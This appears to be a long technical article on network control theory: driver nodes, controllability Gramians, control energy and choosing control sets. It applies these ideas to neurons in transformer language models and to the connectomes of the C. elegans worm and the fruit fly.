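Skip connections are identical self-links, all with a strength of exactly 1, so by Zhao and colleagues' result they can't be what reduces the transformer's driver-node count to one. The count is still one because the layers' dense, unequal links between entries provide a perfect matching. This matching doesn't depend on the self-links in dispute, so both sides would get the same count for a transformer.

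### What 32 layers allow

A count of one also assumes enough time. A single input adds one column to Kalman's matrix at each step, so a stream with 4,096 entries needs at least 4,096 steps, and the model has 32. Suppose an experimenter applies $m$ inputs at each layer. For small inputs, the change in the final stream is

$$\delta x = \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \Phi_\ell\, B_\ell\, u_\ell,$$

where $u_\ell$ holds the $m$ inputs at layer $\ell$, the $m$ columns of $B_\ell$ are the directions they push in, and $\Phi_\ell$ carries a change at that layer through to the end. The sum mixes at most $32m$ columns, so the changes it can produce have at most $32m$ dimensions. Full control of the stream requires

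$$32m \ge 4{,}096, \qquad m \ge 128.$$

One input at each of the 32 layers reaches at most 32 dimensions, less than 1% of the final stream's 4,096. With $m$ inputs per layer, the limit is $32m$ dimensions, even for large inputs, because a smooth function of $32m$ numbers can't fill a space with more than $32m$ dimensions. Reaching all 4,096 dimensions therefore takes at least 128 inputs per layer, and an experimenter who sets that many numbers could overwrite the final stream directly instead.

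Shifting one behavioural score takes only one input with a nonzero gain. The gain is zero only when the input's direction is exactly perpendicular to the direction that raises the score fastest. But in a residual stream 4,096 wide, a random direction typically has about 1/64 of the gain of the best direction of the same length, since $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$.

Cowan and colleagues point out that even if one input can drive a system to any state, the system may not stay there, and that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. Holding a model's refusal rate, politeness and accuracy at chosen levels through a long text would therefore take at least three independent inputs.

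### Choosing components from the counts

More than half of the units are drivers under one count, while any single entry of the residual stream is enough to control the network under the other. Neither count helps much with choosing ten neurons.

When every unit is a node, all 14,336 neurons in a layer have the same neighbours, so swapping two of them leaves the graph unchanged. Any 10,240 of them can be that layer's drivers, and the number of possible choices has more than 3,700 digits. In Liu and Barabási's terms, every neuron is intermittent and appears in about 71% of the minimum sets. The 4,096 entries before the first layer are critical, and all later stream entries are redundant. *Emergence of bimodality in controlling complex networks* (2015) contrasts centralised control, where few nodes can ever be drivers, with distributed control, where many can. A transformer drawn this way clearly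 belongs to the distributed group, with 78% of its nodes in at least one minimum set.

Scoring the nodes over many driver sets, as Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer proposed, doesn't help. If swapping two neurons leaves the graph unchanged, any score that depends only on the wiring, such as degree or control contribution, must be the same for both.

Pruning the weak links or using a score based on the weights would break the ties, but the ranking would then depend on connection strengths, which structural controllability was meant to do without.

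### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have chosen driver nodes in a trained neural network by maximum matching and then tested them by intervening. The closest is probably *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes graphs built from the neurons' activity on each text. Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while disabling the neurons with the highest degree, which need not be driver nodes, lowered it by at least 20%. Disabling the most active neurons also lowered it by at least 20%, so much of the damage may have little to do with the graph, although disabling neurons by degree did far more harm in the largest model.

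Other researchers have found influential neurons without using driver nodes. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts methods from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that work together. Masking certain groups, typically less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the model. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) selects neurons for multiple-choice tasks by estimating how much each one contributes to the answer. Liu found that single neurons can also steer a model, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer about as well as trained methods. These studies all chose neurons by their activity, their effects or what they write to the residual stream.

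Disabling neurons is also a poor test of driver nodes, because it shows only whether the model needs them, while a driver node is supposed to help move the system to a chosen state. In the dense graph, a layer's drivers are an arbitrary 10,240 of its neurons, so they should move the system no better than any other 10,240. Testing a pruned graph might give a different result, but nobody seems to have tried it.

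## Estimating how much force a control set needs

A control set can pass Kalman's test and still need an enormous input, as in the two-node example with a very weak link. Anyone who knows the connection strengths can calculate that input in advance and compare control sets by the force they need.

### The controllability Gramian

The usual measure of force is control energy, the sum of the squared inputs over all steps and all control points. Suppose every node starts at zero and the system has $T$ steps to reach the state $x$. The least energy that will do it is

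$$E(x) = x^{\top} W^{-1} x, \qquad W = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} A^k B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^k.$$

The matrix $W$ is the controllability Gramian. Its $k$-th term describes where an input has spread $k$ steps after it enters. $W$ equals the $T$-block Kalman matrix times its own transpose, so it is invertible exactly when the system is controllable in $T$ steps.

For the two-node system with the input at node 1 and two steps,

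$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reaching the target $(0,1)$ therefore requires an energy of 1.25. This matches the inputs of 1 and −0.5 calculated earlier, since $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. Allowing more time never raises the energy required, and with unlimited time it falls to about 0.42.

A change of length 1 along an eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes energy $1/\lambda$. The energy for a change of length 1 therefore ranges from $1/\lambda_{\max}$ to $1/\lambda_{\min}$, which is the worst-case energy. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.64 and 0.61, so this energy is between 0.61 and 1.64. Moving both nodes the same way takes the least energy, and moving them in opposite ways takes the most.

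### A chain of ten nodes

The force needed can differ far more than this, as *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) shows with a simple chain. Each node sends half its value to the next node and keeps nothing, and the only input enters at node 1. The chain passes Kalman's test at any length.

A pulse loses half its size at every link. With ten nodes, setting node 10 to 1 and all the others to 0 takes a pulse of $2^9 = 512$, which is an energy of

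$$512^2 = 4^9 = 262{,}144.$$

Setting only node 2 to a value of 1 takes 4 units of control energy. If the chain had twenty nodes, setting the last one to 1 would take about 275 billion. Extra time doesn't help, because nothing in the chain accumulates. If the equipment can't deliver a pulse larger than 100, node 10 can never reach 1, so the chain is controllable in theory but not in practice.

Adding a second input at node 6 cuts the worst-case energy by a factor of 1,024. The node that needs the most energy is now node 5, four links from the first input, at $4^4 = 256$. Node 10 needs slightly less, because both inputs can contribute. To keep the worst case at 256 as the chain grows, an experimenter has to add an input every five nodes, so a chain of 1,000 nodes needs 200 inputs, even though its driver-node count is still one.

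The worst-case energy is high because each link halves the signal, and length raises the energy only by compounding that loss. If each link doubled the signal instead, the worst-case energy would be 1 for a chain of any length.

### Energy and network size

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a similar limit for a broad class of networks. Suppose a network is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than 1 in size, and symmetric, meaning that each link has the same strength in both directions. If $\rho$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue, a control set of $m$ nodes has

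$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(W)} \;\ge\; (1-\rho^2)\,\rho^{-2(\lceil N/m\rceil - 1)}.$$

With $m$ fixed, this bound grows exponentially with the number of nodes $N$. For a network of 1,000 nodes with $\rho = 0.9$, it is about $5\times10^{90}$ for one control node, 220 million for ten and 1.3 for a hundred. The true energy may be higher.

This is because each step adds at most $m$ new directions to those the inputs can reach. At least one direction therefore cannot be reached until an input has passed through the network about $N/m$ times, and each pass shrinks the input by a factor of at least $\rho$. The number of control nodes has to grow in proportion to the size of the network to keep the worst-case energy below a fixed limit.

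The limit also applies to some unstable and asymmetric networks, under two conditions. The number of eigenvalues with magnitude below some fixed $\mu < 1$ must grow in proportion to $N$, and the eigenvectors must not get closer and closer to parallel as the network grows. A network with strong links in one direction and weak ones in the other can violate the second condition.

The effect of diameter, the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two nodes, depends on these conditions. Bianchin, Pasqualetti and Zampieri, in *The Role of Diameter in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, studied networks whose links run both ways, possibly with unequal strengths. They required that, around every loop, the product of the strengths be the same clockwise and anticlockwise. Every such network without loops meets this requirement automatically. If $d$ is the diameter, and $a_{\max}$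 and $a_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest link strengths, then

$$\lambda_{\min}(W) \;\le\; \left(\frac{a_{\max}}{a_{\min}}\right)^{2d} \frac{\mu^{2(\lceil n_\mu/m\rceil - 1)}}{1-\mu^2},$$

where $n_\mu$ is the number of eigenvalues no larger than $\mu$ in size. Unequal links can help by at most the first factor, which grows exponentially with the diameter. The second factor shrinks exponentially with network size if $n_\mu$ grows in proportion to $N$. With a fixed number of control nodes and bounded link strengths, the second factor wins whenever the diameter grows more slowly than the network. A branching tree with a million nodes has a diameter of only about 38, so a few control nodes would need enormous energy.

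A network with a large diameter can escape the limit. Bianchin and colleagues describe a ring whose links have strength 1.12 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, with weak links where the ring closes. A single node controls it, and the worst-case energy stayed close to 1 for rings of up to 100 nodes. This ring behaves much like the chain with doubling links. Diameter alone therefore doesn't predict control energy, because distance raises the energy needed when signals fade along the way but not when they grow.

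These limits probably don't apply directly to a transformer. Its skip connections carry every value forward at full strength, so many eigenvalues may be close to or above 1, and its links need not be symmetric.

### When the calculation itself fails

In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013), Sun and Motter tried to compute the minimum-energy inputs for random networks. Most of the networks had 100 to 300 nodes and an average of ten links per node. In theory, one control node was enough for each network. They counted an attempt as successful if the computed final state was within one millionth of the target.

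The success rate stayed at zero with few control nodes, then jumped to almost one when about 20% of the nodes received inputs. The jump was sharper in larger networks. Choosing the nodes with the most or fewest links, instead of random ones, made almost no difference.

The calculation failed because it requires the inverse of $W$. The ratio of the smallest eigenvalue of $W$ to the largest fell exponentially as the network grew or the number of control nodes shrank. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and when the ratio drops below roughly $10^{-10}$, rounding errors make the answer unreliable. Extra digits help only a little, because the ratio falls so fast. This problem can't be detected from Kalman's matrix. For a one-way chain in continuous time, Kalman's matrix can be the identity, the easiest matrix to invert, even when $W$ is almost impossible to invert.

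This is evidence about computing the inputs. Sun and Motter didn't report how the energy grows, but if the largest eigenvalue stays about the same, a tiny ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest means that the smallest is tiny and the worst-case energy is therefore high.

They also found that the route to a nearby target can be very long. Take two nodes that obey

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1.$$

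To lower $x_2$ even slightly, the input must first make $x_1$ negative and then bring it back. In networks of 100 nodes with inputs at 15 of them, routes to targets only 0.01 away had an average length of about 100,000. A linear model of a nonlinear system is accurate only near the state where it was fitted, and a route this long would leave that region. A plan to set many of a language model's internal values exactly could fail for this reason, even if the linear model predicts small changes well.

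### Average and modal controllability

Researchers often want a score for each node instead of an energy for each target. Average controllability is the trace of the Gramian $W_i$ for an input at node $i$ alone:

$$\mathrm{AC}_i = \operatorname{tr} W_i = \sum_{k} \lVert A^k e_i \rVert^2.$$

Here $e_i$ is a pulse of 1 at node $i$, so the score adds up the squared responses of all nodes at all later steps. The name is misleading because the average energy over all directions depends on the trace of $W^{-1}$, so a high score doesn't guarantee a low average energy.

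Modal controllability measures a node's influence on patterns of activity that decay quickly. For a symmetric network, Pasqualetti and colleagues define it as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j} (1-\lambda_j^2)\, v_{ij}^2,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the $j$-th eigenvalue of $A$ and $v_{ij}$ is node $i$'s entry in the matching eigenvector of length 1. Each eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape and changes by a factor of $\lambda_j$ at every step. Patterns with $\lambda_j$ near zero vanish fastest and get the most weight.

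A hub with two leaves, joined by two-way links of strength 0.5, shows how the scores can disagree:

| Node | Average controllability | Modal controllability | Can control the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2.0 | 0.50 | No |
| Either leaf | 1.5 | 0.75 | Yes |

The hub has higher average controllability than either leaf, but an input at the hub can't control the network because it always moves both leaves equally. An input at one leaf can set all three nodes.

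Modal and average controllability are almost opposites by construction. In a symmetric network, a node's modal controllability is exactly 1 minus the sum of its squared link strengths, while its average controllability is 1 plus that sum plus terms for longer paths. If the links are weak, both scores mostly measure how strongly a node connects to its neighbours, which can be measured without control theory. Neuroscientists have nonetheless used both scores to rank brain regions, and they dispute whether any single region can control the brain.

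### Choosing a set of nodes

The actuator problem is to find the fewest nodes that make a network controllable. Olshevsky (2013) proved in *Minimal Controllability Problems* that this is NP-hard when the link strengths are known, and that even approximating the minimum to within a factor of $c \log N$ is NP-hard for some constant $c$.

The proof uses the fact that, if the eigenvalues of $A$ are all different, a control set works exactly when every eigenvector of $A^{\top}$ has a nonzero entry at some node in the set. Choosing nodes is then a hitting-set problem, in which we are given a collection of groups and must find the fewest members that include at least one from each group. With the groups {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, no single member is in all three, so the answer is two. Olshevsky showed how to turn any hitting-set problem into a control problem, so the control problem is at least as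 hard.

A greedy method adds one node at a time, always the one that most increases the rank of Kalman's matrix. The size of the set it finds is within a factor proportional to $\log N$ of the minimum, which is about as good as any fast method can guarantee. It usually does much better. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Olshevsky's random test networks of up to 100 nodes, the method never needed more than two nodes, and in over 99% of cases it needed only one. So the smallest set is easy to find for many networks, but controlling the network from that set may take far too much energy to be useful.

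A more practical approach is to fix the number of nodes and choose the set with the best Gramian. The Gramian of a set is the sum of the Gramians of its members. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) uses this to show when greedy selection is guaranteed to perform well. A measure has diminishing returns if adding a node to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained within it. If such a measure also never falls when a node is added, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement over the starting set.

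| Measure to improve | Meaning | Guarantee for greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $W$ | Total response to the inputs | Finds the best set |
| Log determinant of $W$ | Volume of states reachable with one unit of energy | At least 63% of the best improvement |
| Rank of $W$ | Number of reachable dimensions | At least 63% of the best improvement |
| Trace of $W^{-1}$ | Average energy | No general 63% guarantee |
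| Smallest eigenvalue of $W$ | Worst-case energy | No general 63% guarantee |

The guarantee for the log determinant assumes that the starting set already makes the network controllable. Average energy does not always show diminishing returns. *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy* (2016) gave a counterexample with two state variables and five possible inputs, contradicting a proof that Summers and colleagues had published. Their proof assumed that if one positive matrix is larger than another, its square is also larger, which isn't always true. In *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017), Summers and Kamgarpour derived guarantees for some measures without diminishing returns. These guarantees depend on how far the measure is from having diminishing returns.

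The measure with the best guarantee, the trace, can produce a poor control set. In the ten-node chain, nodes 1 and 2 have the highest average controllability, so maximising the trace selects both. The worst-case energy is then about 52,400, compared with 256 for nodes 1 and 6. The trace measures the total response, so it can be high even if the two inputs have almost the same effects.

Summers and colleagues tested greedy selection by choosing 7 nodes out of 25 to maximise the log determinant, a problem small enough to check every set. The greedy set reached about 99% of the best value and beat 99.93% of all sets. Every possible set scored above 63% of the best value, the minimum guaranteed for greedy selection, so the 99% is less impressive than it sounds. In another 500 random systems, the greedy set always beat at least 99.5% of the alternatives. Checking every set soon becomes impossible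 as networks grow. Their model of the European power grid has 2,701 possible places for a control device, and choosing ten gives about $5.6\times10^{27}$ combinations.

Pasqualetti and colleagues divided a network into clusters and placed control nodes on the boundaries between them. On models of a power grid, a social network and a spreading infection, with 86 to 118 nodes, this placement needed less worst-case energy than choosing nodes by maximising the trace or at random. The method suits networks of weakly linked clusters. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Duan, Nishikawa and Motter, 2022) also uses locality to place driver nodes in large networks, including some with nonlinear dynamics.

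### Controllability scores

Recent work avoids the combinatorial search by spreading a fixed budget over all the nodes. In *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention*, Sato (2026) gives node $i$ a share $p_i$ of the budget, with the shares adding up to 1. The Gramian becomes

$$W(p) = \sum_i p_i W_i,$$

and the best shares are the nodes' scores. The volumetric score maximises the determinant of $W(p)$, and the average-energy score minimises the trace of its inverse. Both are convex problems, so a computer can find the best shares without trying combinations of nodes.

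These two scores treat every direction of change as equally important. Sato cites a target controllability score from 2025 as an example of work that restricts the calculation to chosen outputs, and proposes a version weighted by task:

$$J(p) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W(p)^{-1} M\right), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[z z^{\top}].$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the desired final state and the state the system would reach without intervention, and $M$ averages over the changes the user expects to need. For two identical, unconnected nodes, the ordinary average-energy score gives each node half the budget. If the task requires moving node 1 three times as far as node 2, the weighted score gives node 1 three quarters of the budget.

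Sato tested this on maps of the brain's wiring from 88 people, with 90 regions in each map. The target state had activity in five regions, and those five scored highest. This is weak evidence that the method finds useful places to intervene, because acting directly on the regions whose activity needs to change is the obvious choice. The test does show how much the task matters, since across all regions the weighted score had an average correlation of −0.25 with the ordinary average-energy score and 0.55 with the volumetric one.

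The scores also don't directly give a small control set. The best solution may give every node some of the budget, and keeping only the ten highest-scoring nodes could leave a set that needs much more energy or can't control the network at all.

### The energy for one chosen change

Worst-case energy is usually the wrong measure for steering, because few people want the change that takes the most energy. The energy needed depends heavily on the target even in the ten-node chain, where setting node 2 takes 4 units and setting node 10 takes 262,144.

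Choosing nodes to reach one complete target state is surprisingly harder than choosing them for full control. Ballotta and colleagues describe a proof that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can come close to the logarithmic approximation factor that greedy selection achieves for full controllability. Full control is a covering problem, which greedy methods handle well. Reaching one state requires finding the fewest columns of a matrix that combine into a particular vector, and a column that looks useless alone may be essential in combination with others.

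Steering usually asks for much less than a complete state. Suppose the only aim is to change a score $y = h^{\top}x$ by an amount $s$, and the rest of the state can end up anywhere. The least energy is

$$E = \frac{s^2}{h^{\top} W h}.$$

If the score is the sum of all ten nodes in the chain, raising it by 1 from node 1 takes a control effort of only 0.75. The best input mostly moves the first few nodes and barely moves the ones that are harder to move.

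Choosing the control set is also easy in this case. Let $g_{ik}$ be the gain of control point $i$ when the input enters $k$ steps before the end. Then

$$h^{\top} W h = \sum_{i}\sum_k g_{ik}^2,$$

so each control point makes its own separate contribution. The best set of ten is simply the ten points with the largest sums of squared gains. This follows from the result of Summers and colleagues that greedy selection is exact for any weighted trace of the Gramian. They note that their results extend to systems whose rule changes over time, as a transformer's does from layer to layer. Ten equally good control points need a tenth of the energy of one, and each needs only a tenth of the dose.

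Holding a second score fixed makes the change more expensive. If random inputs at the control points move the two scores with correlation $r$, the energy rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

That is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99. The control points' contributions also can no longer be calculated separately and added, so ranking the points one by one may miss the best set. A neuron with a modest effect on refusal can be more useful than a stronger one if it also cancels an unwanted change in politeness.

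In a language model, energy is only a proxy for how much an intervention damages the output. Large inputs take no more electricity than small ones, but they can degrade the output, and two interventions with the same energy can do very different amounts of damage. The formulas also assume a linear response, so they are most useful for comparing small inputs.

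## Predicting which neurons matter in the worm and the fly

The best-known experimental test of structural controllability used *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The adult has 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise each one in any worm, kill that neuron with a laser and film how the worm moves afterwards. *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Yan, Vértes and colleagues, 2017) used the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, to predict which neurons the worm needs in order to move properly.

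Their network has 279 neurons and 95 muscles as nodes. The links are 2,194 one-way connections between neurons, 1,028 gap junctions (electrical contacts that count as links in both directions) and 552 connections from neurons to muscles.

A worm backs away from a touch near the head and moves forward after a touch near the tail. Yan and colleagues therefore treated this as a target-control problem, with the touch receptors as inputs and the muscles as targets. They counted how many muscles the receptors could control independently and found 89 of 95 in the intact worm.

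Next, they deleted each of the 103 classes of neurons in turn and counted again. The count fell for only nine classes: the seven main classes of motor neurons, which connect directly to muscles, an interneuron class called AVA, and a single neuron called PDB. A second analysis, with the motor neurons as targets, added the classes AVB, AVD and PVC. Earlier experiments had already linked 11 of these 12 classes to movement, so the only new prediction was PDB.

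### Why losing PDB costs one muscle

Signals from the touch receptors can still reach every muscle without the motor neuron PDB, so a search for broken paths would not identify PDB. Yan and colleagues instead examined a group of seven muscles that receive these signals through only five motor neurons, including PDB.

The five motor neurons carry five independent signals. Only three receptors detect touch at the front, but each can contribute several signals through routes of different lengths. Five signals can set at most five of the seven muscles independently, so the other two have to move in some fixed relation to the rest, like two leaves driven by the same hub. Without PDB, only four signals get through, and the worm can still move all seven muscles but can control only four of them independently.

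The same reasoning distinguishes neurons within a class. The six DD neurons, DD01 to DD06, have broadly similar connections, but the analysis predicted that only the last three matter individually. Those three belong to a group in which 13 motor neurons serve 15 muscles, so losing any one of them means one fewer muscle can be controlled. The first three belong to a group of 27 neurons serving 16 muscles, which leaves enough neurons to control the same muscles if one is lost.

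### The laser tests

Yan and colleagues killed PDB in 43 worms and compared them with 35 controls that went through the same handling without the laser. Worms sometimes make very sharp turns, usually towards the belly side. In the controls, 81.9% of these turns were towards the belly, compared with 63.8% in worms without PDB. (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018), in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, give the figures as 86% and 66%.) The DD neurons also behaved as predicted:

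| Neuron killed | Worms | Controls | Predicted to matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 43 | 35 | Yes | Fewer sharp turns towards the belly |
| DD02 | 52 | 58 | No | No significant change |
| DD03 | 21 | 23 | No | No significant change |
| DD04 | 18 | 23 | Yes | Less tail movement |
| DD05 | 48 | 58 | Yes | Less tail movement |

All five predictions were correct, and guessing at even odds would achieve that only 1 time in 32. But the effects are small. Worms without PDB still crawl, and most of their sharp turns are still in the usual direction.

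The statistics are also weaker than they look. Yan and colleagues ran several tests at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple testing. For PDB, they report four measures of body shape with p-values between 0.015 and 0.043, none of which would pass a Bonferroni correction for four tests. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* (Chew, Walker and colleagues, 2017) describes software that computed 702 features for each video, which makes chance findings more likely, although the main analysis used only a few of them. The result for turns is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.0005, but the test treats each turn as independent even though there were more turns than worms.

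The two null results are weak evidence too. Towlson and colleagues note that worms with a mutation that severely impairs signalling from every neuron still overlap with normal worms on the same measures of posture. If those measures can miss such a severe defect, they could easily miss the loss of DD03 in 21 worms. The worms were also filmed crawling freely on food, without being touched, although the predictions concern the response to touch.

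A simpler method might have made the same predictions. For both PDB and the DD neurons, the explanation is essentially a comparison of the number of motor neurons with the number of muscles they serve. Yan and colleagues showed that their method does better than looking for broken paths, but they didn't compare it with a simple count of neurons and muscles.

The main limitation for choosing control points is that disabling a neuron, in the worm as in a language model, shows only whether it is needed. Stimulating PDB might do nothing useful. Maximum matching, which does aim to find places for inputs, gives a different answer. Badhwar and Bagler (2015), in *Control of Neuronal Network in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that about 30% of motor neurons were drivers, compared with 12% of interneurons and 1% of sensory neurons. They didn't test these drivers by stimulating them.

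### Removing two or three neurons

Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, repeated the calculation for all 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triplets of neurons to find those that the worm can lose one at a time but not together. They found 57 such pairs, and 46 triplets that contain none of these pairs and no neuron that matters alone.

One of the pairs is VA09 and VA10. Two muscles near the tail receive input from only four neurons, including these two, and the four probably carry three independent signals. Losing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals for the two muscles, but losing both probably leaves only one, so the muscles can no longer move independently. Most of the triplets are just as local. For example, four muscles receive input from only six neurons, so removing any three of the six leaves three signals for four muscles. These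 six neurons account for 20 of the 46 triplets.

Towlson and Barabási published these results as predictions, without laser tests. They considered only 27 of the 57 pairs ready for testing, because the other 30 involve neurons in parts of the worm where the wiring data are incomplete or missing. The experiments would be laborious, since a proper test of a triplet also has to include every pair within it, along with controls. The expected effect is the loss of independent control over a single muscle.

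Few combinations appeared, so in this model a neuron that has no effect alone rarely becomes important in combination. This matters for finding small control sets, but it may be partly a product of the method, which checks only whether the number of controllable muscles falls. The method can't detect two neurons that each weaken a muscle slightly and together weaken it a lot.

### Whether a linear model is good enough

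All these counts come from a linear model, but neurons are not linear. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) argued that linear theory can pick out the wrong nodes. Hubs mattered most in the nonlinear networks they studied, while the linear theory ranked nodes with few links highest.

Towlson and colleagues, the same seven researchers who wrote the original study, had defended the linear model a year earlier. If a linear approximation is controllable along a given course of activity, the nonlinear system is too. The worm's neural activity seems to move between a few steady or repeating patterns, so a linear model around each one may be a reasonable guide. They also cite simulations of nonlinear neurons that agreed with linear predictions.

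This guarantee works in only one direction, as Towlson and colleagues acknowledge. If the linear model is uncontrollable, the nonlinear system may or may not be. Each laser prediction is that the worm will lose some control, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

Another problem is the dispute over self-links that Cowan and colleagues began. Yan and colleagues assumed that activity fades at one rate in all neurons and at another in all muscles. Towlson and colleagues agree that a separate rate for every cell would be more realistic, but they left that case for later work. If all the rates were independent, every muscle that signals could reach would be controllable, and removing PDB would not reduce the number of controllable muscles. Towlson and colleagues reply that the one-input result requires a signal applied directly to every node,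 but it requires only a path to each node.

The original count may still be a useful guide, because muscles with nearly equal rates would take enormous inputs to set separately. But the prediction would then depend on energy as well as wiring.

Towlson and colleagues also suspect that treating gap junctions as ordinary links made the worm seem more controllable than it is. When they left gap junctions out, the analysis recovered all 12 original classes and added five more. Two of the five, AVJ and PVR, had no known role in movement.

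### Wiring compared with measured signals

A wiring diagram can also be wrong about which neurons affect each other. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly by activating one neuron at a time with light in 113 immobilised worms and recording the activity of the other neurons in the head. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those possible. By a strict statistical standard, one neuron reliably affected the other in 1,310 of these pairs (6%).

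Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, but many of these pairs reliably had little or no effect. Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment using the connectome, basing the strength of each link on the number of contacts. The predicted response sizes fitted the measured ones worse than a single average value would have. Choosing the best possible strengths and signs for the existing links improved the fit, but it was still poor.

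Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without direct connections, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. The fit improved somewhat in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling. An earlier version of the study, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), describes how the neuron RID strongly affects three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

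Yan and colleagues had tested whether their predictions would survive wiring errors by randomly changing up to 100 links, and all except the one for AVA held up well. But random changes are a poor model of a whole layer of missing signals. The atlas covers only the head, so it doesn't directly test the predictions for PDB or the DD neurons.

The mismatch is especially clear for hubs. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two networks for the same 188 head neurons. Each network had a "rich club" of hubs that are densely linked to one another, but only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, were in both clubs. Across all the neurons, the correlation between the number of wired links and the number of measured effects was only 0.22. Uneven sampling may explain some of the mismatch, because neurons that the experimenters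 observed more often tended to have more measured effects, but Dvali and colleagues found that the hubs had more effects than this could explain.

A language model has no unrecorded signals, but direct links could still be a poor guide to effects that pass through many layers.

### Simulating a fly's brain

Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, using simulation instead of controllability. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 127,400 neurons from the fly's connectome in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases. The model's only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse.

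They used the model to search for neurons that control feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its mouthpart, the proboscis. The search had three steps:

1. Activate the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and list the 200 neurons that respond most.
2. Activate each of the 200 alone and record whether MN9 fires.
3. Activate the sugar-sensing neurons again, silence each of the 200 in turn, and record how much MN9's firing falls.

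This identified 47 neurons that were enough to make MN9 fire, 14 of which were also needed for the normal response to sugar. The result depended on the real connection strengths. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled them, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

They then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area, using flies in which light could activate one type at a time:

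| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Will extend | 10 types | 1 type |
| Won't extend | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types. Only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92. The model's positive predictions were more impressive, since ten of the 11 were correct. The predictions depended somewhat on the simulated neurons' activation rate, and quadrupling it added five false positives. The model also identified a small set of neurons in the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae, in agreement with experiments.

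The fly study comes much closer than the worm study to choosing control points, because the experimenters activated neurons and checked whether the intended behaviour followed. The method is also simple, since it needs only a model accurate enough to try each intervention in turn, without driver nodes or a Gramian.

Some of the model's mistakes have likely explanations. One cell type, called Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suggest that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on signalling peptides, which the model leaves out.

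### How much movement follows from the wiring

Two studies from 2026 tested how far this approach extends to whole movements. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, using Shiu and colleagues' settings. They wrote down what would count as success, then activated the neurons at the start of 15 pathways with known roles. Seven pathways met the criteria. Pathways that supplied at least about 2% of their target's input generally worked, while those that supplied 0.03% or less did not.

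Even some of the passes were doubtful. Activating a steering neuron called DNa02 increased the signal to the legs on the same side, as the criterion required. But in the simulated body, a stronger signal on one side turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. The real neuron seems to work by reducing existing activity, which again can't happen in a silent network.

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and had the simulated fly search for odour sources behind walls. It reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring, and 18% when each neuron kept the same number and sign of connections but had different partners.

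The size of this gap is misleading because a hand-written rule did much of the steering. The rule compared the odour on the left and right and computed the turn, while the network supplied a number for how attractive the odour was. In a separate test with three odour sources, the rewired fly found 0.1 on average, but 2.55 when the experimenters fixed the attraction at roughly its normal value. So the real wiring was needed to produce that number, but the experiment doesn't show that the wiring can compute the turn.

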